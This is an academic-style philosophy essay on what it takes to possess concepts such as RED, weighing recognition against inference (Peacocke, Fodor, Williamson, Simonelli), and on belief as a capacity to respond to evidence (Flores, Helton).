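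This gives Peacocke a possible answer to Fodor and Lepore's request for a principle. Witmer suggests that the choice of constitutive uses looks less arbitrary if a single rule of reference explains all of them. For colours, the explanation might be that if being red is having the property that things which look this way normally have, then the look of a rash is a reason to judge that it is red. Learning that the only lamp in the room is red takes that reason away.

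But Peacocke has to give up the form he began with. He now thinks that a thinker's understanding is a kind of tacit knowledge, called an implicit conception. One argument for this is that people can recognise a principle as valid the first time someone states it to them, and something must guide them when they do. The content of this tacit knowledge includes the concept itself, so the theorist has to use the concept to describe what the thinker knows, which the old form did not allow. Peacocke replies that such a description is still worth giving, because we can use our own mastery of the concept to work out what someone with that knowledge would have reason to judge, and then check whether the description is right.

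Witmer accepts this but thinks it changes the project. If a thinker has a concept just when they tacitly know its rule of reference, that condition is already necessary and sufficient, and it is unclear what other possession conditions would add. They might follow from the tacit knowledge, but they would no longer explain what having the concept consists in. This is a loss for anyone who hoped to use possession conditions to find out whether a strange new system has a concept such as redness, because we cannot simply look inside the system for the tacit knowledge.

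Recognition still has a role in the later theory. To have the concept OVAL, a thinker must know that a thing is oval if it has the same shape as things of *this* sort, where "this sort" expresses a capacity to recognise oval things by perception. The idea of sameness then extends the concept to ovals the thinker cannot see, much as the second clause for RED did.

### Recognition as a kind of success

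According to Alan Millar (1991), justified belief comes from the competent exercise of conceptual capacities, some of which include an ability to respond appropriately to current experience. Presumably, having the concept RED involves such an ability and having the concept PRIME NUMBER does not. *Recognitional Abilities and Knowing What One Sees* (Millar 2024) defines a perceptual-recognitional ability as an ability to recognise things that are a certain way as being that way, from how they appear to one of the senses.

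On this account we exercise an ability only when we do what it is an ability to do. If the nurse looks at pale skin under a red lamp and judges that it is red, she has failed to exercise her ability to recognise red things, rather than exercising it badly. Millar (2009) argues that to exercise such an ability is to acquire knowledge, and that we can still be fallible, since having an ability does not guarantee that every attempt to use it will succeed. Ordinary usage gives him some support. Dietz (2022) finds that "recognize" entails knowledge, both in "she recognised that it was a rash" and in "she recognised the rash".

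Peacocke's condition requires only a disposition to judge, and the nurse manifests that disposition even when the lamp misleads her, as long as she takes the light to be normal. Millar's account makes it easier to keep mistakes out of a concept's content. People who take coyotes for dogs are not exercising an ability to recognise dogs, so their mistakes give us no reason to think that their concept covers coyotes. But we can't describe the ability without mentioning what the person recognises the thing *as*. Only someone who has the concept RED can recognise red things as red, so that ability could not appear in a possession condition of the original form. Peacocke appealed to dispositions to avoid this circularity, and as a result his account has more difficulty keeping mistakes out of a concept's content.

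A change in surroundings can also affect whether a person can acquire knowledge by looking, without changing her concepts. If every white bulb in the hospital were replaced with a red one, the nurse could no longer tell red skin from pale skin by sight, but she would still know what it is for skin to be red. Anyone who makes recognition part of having the concept should therefore require a general ability, which she keeps under the red lights, and not an opportunity to use it.

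### The Generality Constraint

A factory sensor that sorts red parts from green ones can't do anything else with redness, such as represent that the manager's car is red. Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint (1982) is a test for conceptual thought that rules out this kind of limitation. If a thinker can think that *a* is F and has a way of thinking about another object *b*, then the thinker must be able to think that *b* is F. Similarly, a thinker who can think that *a* is F and has the concept G must be able to think that *a* is G.

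So if a nurse can think "this rash is red" and "that shirt is green", she must also be able to think "that shirt is red" and "this rash is green". She does not have to believe either of them, or have any reason to. At least in Peacocke's version, the constraint applies only to suitable objects, so it does not require her to make sense of the thought that the number seven is red.

Peacocke derives the constraint from his theory, on which meeting a concept's possession condition is knowing what it is for something to be the concept's reference. Someone who meets the condition for RED knows what it is for an arbitrary object of the right sort to be red. If they can also think about the shirt, they know what it would be for the shirt to be red, and so can entertain that thought. Ludwig notes that the derivation works even if nobody can state possession conditions without circularity, since it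 uses only the connection between having a concept and knowing its reference. The derivation also yields what Peacocke calls the Productivity Principle, that a thinker who acquires a new way of thinking about an object can immediately apply all their old concepts to it. For example, someone who hears of a new patient can immediately wonder whether that patient's rash is red.

Philosophers disagree about how much recombination the constraint should demand. Elisabeth Camp describes an undemanding way of meeting it. An animal that can represent green fruit and blue bugs might also be able to represent blue fruit, but only when it sees some. It might then be unable to do anything useful with the representation, even if a short chain of reasoning from what it already knows would lead to food. A more demanding version requires the animal to combine the elements without waiting for the right stimulus.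 *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong claim and defends a weaker one. Even the weak versions exclude the factory sensor. But none of the versions specifies what the recombined elements are about, so meeting the constraint would show that a system has something like concepts without showing that RED is one of them.

### Which comes first?

Jerry Fodor thinks that this approach is backwards. In *Unpacking a dog*, his review of *A Study of Concepts*, he contrasts it with what he takes to be an older view, on which we identify a concept by what it is a concept of. On that view, DOG is the concept that represents dogs, and a theory of concepts should explain what makes it represent them. To have DOG is to be able to think about dogs as such. "As such" matters because someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs,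 even if they are dogs. People who can think about dogs will usually be able to recognise some of them and draw conclusions about them, but Fodor treats these abilities as consequences of having the concept.

Fodor's main argument is that the abilities that depend on having a concept are too many and too varied for all of them to be required for having it. Someone without DOG could not have the concept DOG BATH, so they would not find it compelling that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, and they could not see at a glance that the object in a shop window is a dog bath and not a bird bath. Yet a person could surely have DOG without either ability. Peacocke therefore needs a principle for deciding which abilities are required, for recognition as well as inference, and Fodor doubts that he can provide one. Even "dogs are animals" would fail if dogs turned out to be Martian robots, an example Fodor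 takes from Putnam. He also doesn't think there is any perceptual judgment that everyone with DOG must be able to make, since it is always possible to overlook a dog.

Peacocke might appeal to his version of Frege's test, which counts two concepts as distinct if swapping one for the other can turn a trivial content into an informative one. Fodor replies with the story of Jones, who was blown up because he did not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. Learning this would have been informative to Jones, but synonyms should express one concept. Peacocke could restrict the test to people who fully understand both words. Fodor answers that this restriction relies on the notion of synonymy, which itself needs explaining.

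The priority objection is weaker than the argument about which abilities count. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, points out that being able to think about dogs is itself an ability, so Fodor's alternative still explains concepts by what thinkers can do. Even if we should ask what concepts are before asking what it takes to have them, the answer to the second question may still involve knowledge or judgment. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, first treats concepts as irreducible entities and then explains possession by a reliable pattern of intuitions.

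On Fodor's view, the assistant has RED if it can think about redness as such, but this also leaves open what would make some state of the assistant represent redness. Fodor's own theory appeals to lawlike connections between concepts and things in the world. On a theory of that kind, a capacity to recognise red things could help to maintain the connection without being part of what it is to have the concept.

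Some of the disagreement between Fodor and Peacocke comes from what each wants a theory of concepts to do. Bradley Rives (2005), in *Concepts: Taking Psychological Explanation Seriously*, argues that Fodor wants it to explain how minds work, while Peacocke mostly wants it to explain what thinkers have reason to believe. Peacocke's later theory is somewhat closer to Fodor's, because the rule of reference now explains the norms for using a concept. But they still disagree about whether those norms are part of the concept's nature.

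### Speakers who reject "every vixen is a vixen"

Timothy Williamson raised a different objection to the idea in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). If understanding "vixen" and "every" requires assent to anything, it should require assent to "every vixen is a vixen". As counterexamples, Williamson describes two speakers who refuse to assent to that sentence.

Peter thinks, as many traditional logicians did, that "every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes, because of a conspiracy theory, that there are no foxes. He therefore thinks that "every vixen is a vixen" is false.

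Stephen has no doubts about foxes, but he does not assent to "every vixen is a vixen" because of his theory of vagueness. He holds that when something is a borderline case of a vixen, as some distant ancestors of modern foxes were, it is neither true nor false that it is a vixen. He also holds that a conditional has no truth value when neither of its parts has one. The general sentence is true only if "if it is a vixen, then it is a vixen" is true of every animal, and on Stephen's theory this conditional is not true of those ancestors.

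Peter and Stephen may be wrong, even silly, but they do not seem to misunderstand English. They talk about vixens as everyone else does, and they can explain their reasons to people who disagree. If we said they meant something different by "every", we would be treating a disagreement about logic as a misunderstanding.

Peacocke's own examples face similar counterexamples. A logician might think that "A and B" lacks a truth value whenever A or B does, and accept any statement that is not false. If A is false and B has no truth value, she will accept "A and B" but reject A, so she will not endorse the inference from "A and B" to A in general. Similarly, a philosopher might conclude from physics that nothing is really coloured. When she looks at a rash in good light, she has exactly the experience that the first clause for RED describes, but declines to judge that the rash is red. She presumably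 understands the word "red" as well as her opponents do.

One reply is that these people still have the relevant disposition, but something blocks it. A fragile glass remains fragile when packed in foam, although it would not break if dropped. Similarly, Peter's theory may stop him from assenting to a sentence that his understanding inclines him to accept. Flores makes a related argument about believers who have a capacity to respond to evidence that does not operate. Smokrovic defends inferentialism along these lines, arguing that normal reasoners have spontaneous and perhaps unconscious default dispositions to accept the simplest correct inferences, and that these dispositions are part of understanding a sentence.

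The reply is most convincing when we can remove whatever masks the capacity. If someone persuades Peter that foxes exist, he will accept "every vixen is a vixen" without being taught any more English. The philosopher who denies that anything is coloured still stops at red lights and picks the ripe tomatoes, and she would immediately describe the rash as red if she gave up her theory. A person who had never acquired the concepts would not change in these ways.

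But Williamson could make his cases harder. Suppose that Stephen has held his theory for forty years and no longer feels any temptation to assent. It is not obvious that he still has a blocked disposition to assent, yet his understanding of "vixen" need not have got worse. The defender could reply that Stephen would soon regain the disposition if he changed his mind. But someone who has forgotten a language may also regain it quickly, and that does not show that they understand it now.

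It may be better to weaken the link between understanding and assent. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* notes that Williamson's official target is the strict claim that a person understands a sentence if and only if they assent to it, and that this is only one way to connect understanding with knowledge. A weaker link might require someone to accept most of the simple inferences involving a concept, but no particular one. Stephen would easily meet this condition, since he reasons normally about foxes almost all the time. A similar condition for RED could require enough of the usual responses to how things look, but no particular one.

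I think this is the best reply, and Williamson's examples do not refute it. But it makes possession conditions much less exact than Peacocke's original form was meant to make them. If no single inference or judgment is necessary, failing one test cannot show that a thinker lacks a concept. The defender must also still explain, in answer to Fodor, which responses belong in the cluster. "Dogs are animals" presumably belongs and the inference about dog baths presumably does not, but counting how many people accept each would not explain why.

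## Whether inference can do without recognition

Williamson's speakers each withhold one kind of response and keep the rest. A different hypothetical speaker has no perceptual response to red things but draws every inference from "it is red" that other people draw. Hyper-inferentialists, who think that inferences among sentences are enough for content, can say that this speaker has the concept RED. Philosophers who require a capacity to recognise red things have to deny this, or at least say that the speaker has not mastered the concept.

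### Swapping "red" and "green"

The main argument for adding recognition uses a very small language, with three colour words and three rules:

- from "it is red", infer "it is coloured";
- from "it is green", infer "it is coloured";
- never accept both "it is red" and "it is green".

If we exchange "red" and "green" everywhere, the rules that each implies "coloured" change places, the rule that they exclude each other stays as it was, and we have the same list as before. Someone who knew only these rules could work out that "coloured" is the general word, because the other two imply it, but not which of the other two means red. They couldn't use the fact that "red" excludes "green" while "green" excludes "red" without already knowing what at least one of the words means. Since the words do differ in meaning, something other than inference must distinguish them, and the obvious candidate is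 how red and green things look.

A hyper-inferentialist can reply that real languages are not symmetrical like this one. Suppose we add "scarlet" and the rule that scarlet things are red. The swap now produces the rule that scarlet things are green, which is not a rule of the language. A critic can repair the swap by adding "emerald" and exchanging it with "scarlet", but then has to do the same for every word connected with "red". Blood is red, so "blood" needs a partner, perhaps "grass". Animals have blood inside them and cows eat grass, so more words need partners, and sooner or later one will have none. Some swaps fail even if we consider only colour words and their relations to each other. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so exchanging "yellow" and "blue" breaks inferences about which of two things is lighter.

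A result in mathematics makes the reply more plausible. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that the chance that a network made by joining points at random has any symmetry approaches zero as the number of points grows. Apart from a single point, the smallest network without any symmetry has six points. Languages are not random networks, but the toy language may be symmetric mostly because it is small.

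The reply relies on inferences such as the one from "blood" to "red", which seem to rest on ordinary facts about the world. A child might know what red is before learning the colour of blood. If only inferences that seem to hold because of what the words mean contribute to content, the inferential roles of "red" and "green" match again, much as Block found with "red" and "blue". So someone who relies on asymmetry has to accept a fairly holistic theory and face Fodor and Lepore's objections to it.

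### Simonelli's rules for seeing

Most people would add another kind of rule to the toy language, under which anyone who sees a red ball may say "the ball is red". Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, argues that an inferentialist cannot use this rule. Inferentialists aim to explain what "red" means by the rules for using it, but this rule allows speakers to use "red" for red things, so it relies on the meaning it is supposed to explain.

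On his diagnosis, an inferentialist who sees the circle has two ways out. The first is to stop explaining content by rules alone, as Michael Kremer does. He holds that a concept needs both inferential connections and application to things in experience, and that neither reduces to the other. The second is to drop the perceptual rule, as Simonelli does. He also argues that Brandom's own theory, properly understood, never contained it.

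Simonelli replaces it with rules about who sees what. Suppose a doctor accepts that the ball is red, that the lighting is good and that the ball is in front of Anna. The doctor is then committed to "Anna is positioned to see that the ball is red". If she also accepts that Anna is a capable perceiver of colours, which she may normally assume of an adult but not of someone colour-blind, she may conclude that Anna sees that the ball is red. Seeing is a way of knowing, so the doctor now has to count Anna as entitled to say that the ball is red. Each step is an inference from claims to other claims, and it is made by the doctor rather than by Anna, who just looks.

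Critics complain that such a theory leaves thought "spinning in the void", a phrase Simonelli takes from the philosopher John McDowell. Simonelli answers that they expect one theory to explain three things. A theory of what "red" means need not explain how Anna knows that a particular ball is red, which she may well know by looking. It also need not explain why English speakers came to have these rules for "red", and that explanation can mention light waves and brains.

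The charge of circularity is less serious for Peacocke, since his possession condition for RED was never meant to define redness. Simonelli's rules for seeing do not solve the problem of swapping "red" and "green", because he writes them with a placeholder for any colour word, so they apply equally to both. They do link colours to visibility in good light, which would distinguish colour words from words for smells. To distinguish "red" from "green", his theory still needs asymmetries between inferences, such as his example of inferring that a red ball is darker than a pink cube.

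### Changing what the words stand for

Another argument works even if English has no symmetry. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the unobserved world. Newman pointed out that if we say only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, we say little more than how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has relations with that structure. Hilary Putnam later used a similar idea to argue that even a complete and true theory would not settle what its words refer to.

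We can illustrate the argument with a red bloodstain, a red tomato, a green leaf and a green lime, of which only the bloodstain is sticky. "Whatever is sticky is red" is then true, and swapping "red" and "green" would make it false, so this language is not symmetrical. But we can keep the sentences the same and change what the words stand for, by pairing the bloodstain with the leaf and the tomato with the lime.

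| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the bloodstain" | the bloodstain | the leaf |
| "the leaf" | the leaf | the bloodstain |
| "red" | bloodstain, tomato | leaf, lime |
| "green" | leaf, lime | bloodstain, tomato |
| "sticky" | bloodstain | leaf |

"The bloodstain is red" is still true, because "the bloodstain" now refers to the leaf and "red" applies to the leaf and the lime. "Whatever is sticky is red" is still true as well. To see why this always happens, let *s* be the pairing, which takes each object to its partner. A name for *a* becomes a name for *s*(*a*), and a predicate that applied to the things in a set F now applies to their partners, *s*[F]. Then

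*a* ∈ F if and only if *s*(*a*) ∈ *s*[F].

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence we build from simple ones with "and", "not" and "all". A speaker could accept all the same sentences and make all the same inferences on either interpretation, even though "red" applies to green things on one of them.

Kuhn's *The Content of Inference* (2024) discusses an argument that Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget aimed at inferentialism about the mind. In their example, the inference from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal" remains valid if "Socrates" refers to Odysseus's dog Argos and "human" applies to Argos and to every human except Socrates. Kuhn extends the argument to whole systems of representation. Two systems that represent the same number of objects could exchange their contents completely, so inference would fix at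 most the meanings of the logical words and the number of objects. He adds that tying some words to the world by other means, such as causal connections, would not fix the meanings of the rest. All the remaining words would still be open to reinterpretation, so the ties would fix content without any help from inference.

This last step seems too strong. Suppose causal connections tie "female" and "parent" to the right people, and a speaker accepts that someone is a mother if and only if she is a female parent. Any interpretation that respects those ties and makes that claim true must apply "mother" to mothers. Inference can therefore give content to a word that has no causal ties of its own, at least when the inference amounts to a definition. It is less clear that "red" could get its content this way from words unrelated to colour.

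One could accept the argument and conclude that nobody's words have a definite reference. *The Price of Inscrutability* argues that this conclusion would undermine our knowledge of what follows from what. An extension of the same kind of argument shows that a word might refer to different things from one moment to the next. But a nurse who reasons from "the rash is red" needs "red" to keep its reference until she reaches her conclusion.

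If reference is definite after all, something must rule out the new interpretations. David Lewis suggested in 1984 that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones where possible. This would exclude the class that contains a dog and leaves out Socrates. It would not by itself favour red over green, since neither looks more natural. But the asymmetries of English might, because an interpretation on which "red" applies to green things would have to give odd references to "blood", "sticky" and much else. Naturalness and asymmetry could perhaps fix what "red" refers to without recognition. Even then, inference would not be enough, because the naturalness of a property is not an inferential relation.

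Kuhn instead thinks some form of inferentialism is so plausible that we should blame the assumption that content consists in assigning objects and sets to words. If contents are inferential roles, the new interpretation no longer describes a rival content. This fits the view of Simonelli, who also refuses to start from reference. But the nurse's belief is about a particular arm, and a theory that doesn't start from reference still has to explain why the colour of that arm determines whether she is right.

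Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that recognition is what must be added to inference. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) shows more simply that inference is not enough, using Putnam's example of two planets where different liquids are called "water". Speakers on the two planets need not be able to tell the liquids apart, which suggests that history or surroundings can fix reference where recognition cannot.

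### PET, FISH and PET FISH

In "There Are No Recognitional Concepts; Not Even RED" (1998), Jerry Fodor argued that being able to recognise things is not even part of having a concept. People can think new thoughts, and the usual explanation is that they combine concepts they already have. Fodor therefore requires the conditions for having a concept to compose, so that someone who meets them for the parts of a complex concept, and knows how to combine those parts, thereby meets them for the whole.

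Fodor then argues that recognition fails this requirement. Nobody can recognise every fish in all conditions, so the capacity can only be to recognise good instances in good conditions. A dog is a good instance of a pet and a trout is a good instance of a fish, but a goldfish, which is a good instance of a pet fish, is not a typical pet or a typical fish. Someone could be good at recognising dogs as pets and trout as fish without being able to tell that a goldfish is a pet fish. If recognition does not compose, Fodor concludes, it is not part of having PET, FISH or any other concept.

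The same is true of RED. A nurse who can recognise rashes and red cups may still miss a red rash on dark skin, where redness often looks purple or brown. She still has the concept RED RASH and can wonder whether the patient has a red rash.

Fodor is right that good instances don't compose, but the requirement he starts from is ambiguous. Recanati, in *The Fodorian fallacy*, accuses him of exploiting an ambiguity of this kind. We can explain how people think new thoughts by saying only that anyone who has the concepts PET and FISH, and can combine them, has PET FISH. Suppose that having PET requires being able to recognise some pets, and having FISH requires being able to recognise some fish. Then having PET FISH requires both abilities, because it requires both concepts, but it doesn't require a further ability to recognise pet fish. Fodor needs the stronger principle that every complex concept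 must have the same kind of condition as its parts, and people's ability to think new thoughts doesn't support that principle.

People usually recognise a water tank by its shape, without seeing any water, so they do not need to be able to recognise water to recognise the tank. But they could not have the concept WATER TANK without having the concept WATER, so WATER TANK requires whatever WATER requires.

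Fodor could object that this reply is ad hoc, because it explains simple and complex concepts by different kinds of capacity. But composition was supposed to make complex concepts depend on simple ones, so we should expect some difference between them. In any case, hyper-inferentialists should not use his argument. He and Lepore had already used composition against inferential roles, with the example of the rattling snake, so anyone who thinks the argument rules out recognition will have trouble keeping inference.

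What survives of it is a more modest conclusion, that plenty of complex concepts require no ability to recognise their instances.

### Words without things, and things without words

In *Lexical Competence* (1997), the philosopher Diego Marconi divides a speaker's mastery of a word into two abilities. Inferential competence connects words with other words, as when someone gives a definition or says that trout are animals. Referential competence connects words with things, as when someone names an object in front of them or points to one on request. Most people have both abilities for most everyday words, so the two are easy to mistake for a single ability.

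Brain damage can separate inference from recognition. Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo (1966) described a man who lost the ability to read and to name colours after a stroke. He gave wrong names to the colours they showed him and could not point to a colour when they named it. He could still match and sort colours, and say what colour familiar things usually are. He kept his inferential competence with colour words but lost his referential competence, although he could still see the differences that the words describe.

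Some patients show roughly the opposite pattern. Heilman, Tucker and Valenstein (1976) reported a patient who could name objects and repeat what people said but had poor comprehension of speech. This case separates recognition from inference less cleanly, because poor comprehension affects much more than the inferences that involve a particular word.

These are single patients, and both had learned language normally before their illness. Their cases show that an adult who has acquired both competences can lose one, but not that someone could acquire one without the other. Geschwind and Fusillo's patient is still a difficulty for the view that having RED requires being able to recognise things as red. When he said that blood is red, he seems to have believed it and known what he was saying. A defender of recognition could reply that he kept a concept he had acquired through sight, or that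 the stroke had only cut off his recognition of red from the word. Either reply is reasonable, but it makes the present ability to apply the word less important than it first seemed.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth are a better test, because they have never been able to see. John Locke thought that they could not understand colour. Trott notes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that a strong form of embodiment theory implies the same. If understanding "that car is red" means simulating the experience of seeing red, someone who has never seen a colour should fail to understand part of the sentence.

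Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, knew about the appearance of animals. Participants did tasks such as ordering animals by size and height and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially about everything except colour. The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants often worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If they had instead learned it by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", the groups should have agreed most about colour, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words.

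Kim and colleagues (2021) then asked what blind people understand about colour in general. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to answer "yellow" for bananas or "red" for stop signs. But both groups judged two bananas, or two stop signs, more likely to share a colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects. Blind people can therefore lack a few facts about red things and still understand very well how colour works.

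Blind people's knowledge of colour may still play a smaller part in their thinking than it does in sighted people's. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) gave people three items at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Colour influenced how sighted participants grouped fruits and vegetables, but it did not influence blind participants' groupings, even among those who knew the items' colours well. Sighted people seem to consider colour when they group fruit, even when no one asks about it.

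Research on colour-blind people tells us less, because most of them see many colours. USC Chan, a school of occupational therapy, reports that colour-blind and colour-seeing adults gave surprisingly similar answers in online surveys that asked them to assign colours to abstract words such as "physics". Stanford Graduate School of Business, apparently describing the same research, says that around 20% to 40% of people in these groups chose the same colour for any given word, compared with 8% by chance. Painters interpreted new colour metaphors better than others did, so practice with colour may add something that ordinary sight does not.

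This doesn't refute Locke outright, because someone could say that blind people have their own concept, RED-AS-DESCRIBED, and sighted people have another. Frege's test leaves open whether blind and sighted people share the concept RED. A person who gained sight could be surprised to learn that red is *that* colour, but so could a sighted French doctor who was unsure of the English word. The surprise shows only that RED is distinct from the concept THAT COLOUR. Since blind and sighted people can disagree about whether a fruit is red and then settle the question together, the simplest view is that they share RED.

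### What each position costs

The most demanding position is that nobody has a concept unless they can recognise things that fall under it. This fits neither PRIME NUMBER nor complex concepts such as PET FISH, and it has obvious trouble with FREEDOM. A defender could say that recognising signs of freedom is enough. But knowing what counts as a sign usually takes inference, in which case recognition no longer explains much.

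Another position requires recognition only for observational concepts such as RED. Peacocke's possession condition has this effect, and it answers the swap directly, since red things and green things look different. But it also implies that people blind from birth have not mastered RED, however well they reason about it. Peacocke can still allow them beliefs about redness through deference to other speakers. However, Burge's patient, the usual model for such beliefs, is wrong about what arthritis is, while the blind participants in the 2021 study understood colour about as well as sighted ones. The position also needs a way to separate observational concepts from the rest. A dermatologist can see at a glance that a rash is eczema, but it is unclear whether that makes ECZEMA observational for her.

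A weaker requirement is that a thinker can recognise things under some of their concepts, but not necessarily all. A blind woman meets it because she can recognise tomatoes by touch and people by their voices, and her inferences connect RED with TOMATO and with what people say they see. This requirement fits the human evidence best, but it doesn't specify how much recognition is enough or how closely it must relate to the concept in question. A machine that recognised a single musical note would meet the requirement, but nobody would think that the note helped it think about redness. And if the link from tomatoes to red distinguishes RED from GREEN, a fact about tomatoes helps fix the content of RED, which brings back the problems of holism.

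The last possibility is that no concept requires recognition. Simonelli and Fodor can both accept this. Fodor would have to find a lawlike connection between redness and a blind person's thoughts, presumably one that depends on other people. Simonelli has to show that Putnam's reinterpretations do not matter to content, or let something other than inference exclude them. If either succeeded, a thinker with no senses could have RED. Studies of blind people do not test that claim, because the participants could all recognise things by touch and hearing and had spent years talking to sighted people.

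## Belief as a capacity to respond to reasons

Someone who daydreams about owning a red sports car can draw the usual inferences about it and could recognise one in the street. These abilities may be part of why her daydream is about something red, but they don't make it a belief. She can keep daydreaming after she looks in her garage and sees only a bicycle, but if she had believed the car was there, she would normally have stopped believing it.

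Flores treats this difference as part of the nature of belief. According to the Evidence-Responsiveness Constraint, necessarily, anyone who believes that *p* has the capacity to rationally update that belief in response to evidence bearing on it. This is only a necessary condition, so a state could meet it and still not be a belief.

### Who is worth arguing with

Flores's argument for the Constraint uses a method from work on knowledge. Edward Craig and Michael Hannon ask what people need the concept of knowledge for, and answer that they need it to identify good informants. They then work out when a concept with that purpose would apply, and compare the result with how people use the word. Flores does the same for belief, and also asks whether science and ethics give us reason to keep such a concept.

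The proposed purpose is to identify people with whom others can reason about *p*. If a nurse thinks her colleague believes a rash is an allergic reaction, she can show him a negative allergy test and expect him to take it into account. If he is only pretending to believe it, to calm the patient, the test gives him no reason to stop. The idea comes from Sellars, who also required that a thinker be able to justify what they say. Flores drops this requirement, which animals and infants could not meet.

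One might object that we attribute beliefs to explain and predict behaviour. Flores agrees but replies that desires explain behaviour too, so the objector has to specify which explanatory role belongs to belief and why we want a word for it. Functionalists have at least tried to specify that role, so the reply rules out neither purpose. The two purposes could conflict over a state that guides behaviour as a belief would but never responds to evidence.

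Flores gets from this purpose to the Constraint by starting with what the nurse needs in order to change her colleague's mind during a coffee break. He must be there, they must be able to communicate, he must be likely to respond to her evidence before the break ends in ways she considers rational, and she must be able to tell that he is likely to. Most of this is irrelevant to whether he has the belief, since he would still have it if he were on holiday or if she had misjudged him. Because everyone uses the concept of belief, it can't depend on one nurse's schedule or on her opinions about what is rational. Flores removes these details, which leaves a connection between evidence and rational change.

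How responsive a belief must be to evidence is hard to specify. If good evidence had to change a belief on every occasion, no matter who offered it, many ordinary beliefs would not qualify. If it only had to be possible for evidence to change it, a fantasy that some freak accident could dislodge would qualify. Requiring a certain probability that evidence would change the belief does no better, because any threshold would separate attitudes that work in almost the same way, and the probability depends heavily on who is doing the persuading.

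Treating belief as a capacity to respond to reasons avoids these difficulties. Something about the attitude itself produces rational changes in suitable circumstances, which gives other people a reason to offer evidence, but the capacity can fail on a particular occasion. A capacity also has a function, which sets a standard for whether its exercise succeeds or fails. Flores uses this to explain why we criticise beliefs, but not daydreams, as irrational.

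The weakest part of the conclusion is the word "necessarily". Flores is open to a milder view on which beliefs typically respond to evidence but some do not. The argument from purpose does not clearly rule this out, since a concept can serve its purpose well without fitting every case.

### Masks

A mask stops a capacity from operating without removing it, as foam packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. A wish to keep a belief can mask the capacity to respond to evidence, just as distraction or social pressure can. A father who refuses to accept that his son steals may therefore still count as believing that his son does not steal, provided that he would accept the evidence if he were less afraid of it.

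Clinical delusions are a hard case because patients hold on to them against overwhelming evidence. Flores argues that they are still beliefs, and that the patients' capacity to respond to evidence is heavily masked. Many patients make an effort to avoid counter-evidence, which would be odd if it could not affect them. Many also give up their delusions in cognitive behavioural therapy, where they examine the evidence against them. The therapy results support Flores's view better, since people also avoid things merely because they are unpleasant. But these results concern patients who recover, so they are weaker evidence that the capacity exists in patients who never respond to evidence.

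By the Constraint's test, an attitude is not a belief if a person receives evidence about *p* in suitable conditions, with no mask at work, and still does not rationally update the attitude. Flores's example is a teacher who imagines a tropical holiday while marking essays in her flat. She can clearly respond to evidence, because she still believes that she is in the flat, but she goes on imagining the holiday, so the imagining is not a belief.

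We need independent signs of a mask to apply this test. If we could explain every failure to update by an unidentified mask, the Constraint would exclude nothing. As with Williamson's speakers, the best sign is that the person responds once we remove the supposed mask.

Flores also wants the Constraint to allow for animal beliefs, and it can, because responding rationally to evidence requires neither language nor reflection. A honeybee that watches another bee's dance seems to update its map of where the pollen is. Caterpillars climb trees towards the light and find food at the top, as if responding to evidence about which way is up. But if an experimenter puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve, because more light in one eye slows the legs on that side and turns the caterpillar towards the light regardless of anything else.

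Flores excludes attitudes controlled only by associative learning, arguing that association needs repeated experience, while a single piece of evidence can create or end a belief. But some associations form after one bad meal, so this contrast can't be quite right. The caterpillar suggests that a better test is whether the animal can take anything else into account.

### Helton's stronger requirement

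Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, reaches a similar conclusion from what believers ought to do:

- Anyone who believes that *p*, and has strong and undefeated evidence against it, has a rational obligation to revise the belief, though other obligations may outweigh this one.
- Anyone with a rational obligation to revise a mental state is able to do so, using psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
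- So anyone who believes that *p* and has such evidence is able to revise the belief, using mechanisms and skills she already has.

The revision need not be voluntary. People are able to fall asleep and to recognise a friend's voice, though they do neither by choice. But the person must already have the ability. A Mandarin text that disproves someone's belief does not oblige her to revise it if she can't read Mandarin, even if she could learn to.

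A person's other mental states do not excuse her from revising a belief. Helton imagines a juror who loathes the defendant, attends only to the incriminating evidence and concludes that he is guilty. She ought to revise that belief even if she can't do so while she loathes him. On Helton's account, a state can still be a belief when emotions or other beliefs prevent the person from revising it, but not when she lacks the mechanism or skill to do so.

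This makes Helton's requirement stronger than the Constraint in some cases. According to Flores, delusional patients who get better at overriding their cognitive biases find it easier to give up their delusions, which suggests that poor control over those biases was masking their capacity to respond to evidence. If these patients instead gained a new skill, and could not have revised the delusion without it, then on Helton's view the delusion was not a belief until they gained that skill. Flores also rejects Helton's first premise. A bee's belief can adjust well or badly to evidence, but blaming the bee makes no sense, so not every believer is obliged to revise.

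Bergamaschi Ganapini raises the worry that demanding views of this kind leave us with only a small group of very rational beliefs. Helton answers that people can revise their beliefs far more than they do. For instance, they moderate their opinions when an experimenter encourages them to consider evidence on the other side.

Both views do exclude one kind of state that most people would call a belief. Helton describes Sheryl, who learns that the local farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to revise this one opinion but otherwise doesn't affect her mind. Friends tell her that the market has moved to Sundays, and she even visits it on a Sunday, but she keeps turning up to shop on Fridays. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays, and that her state must be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

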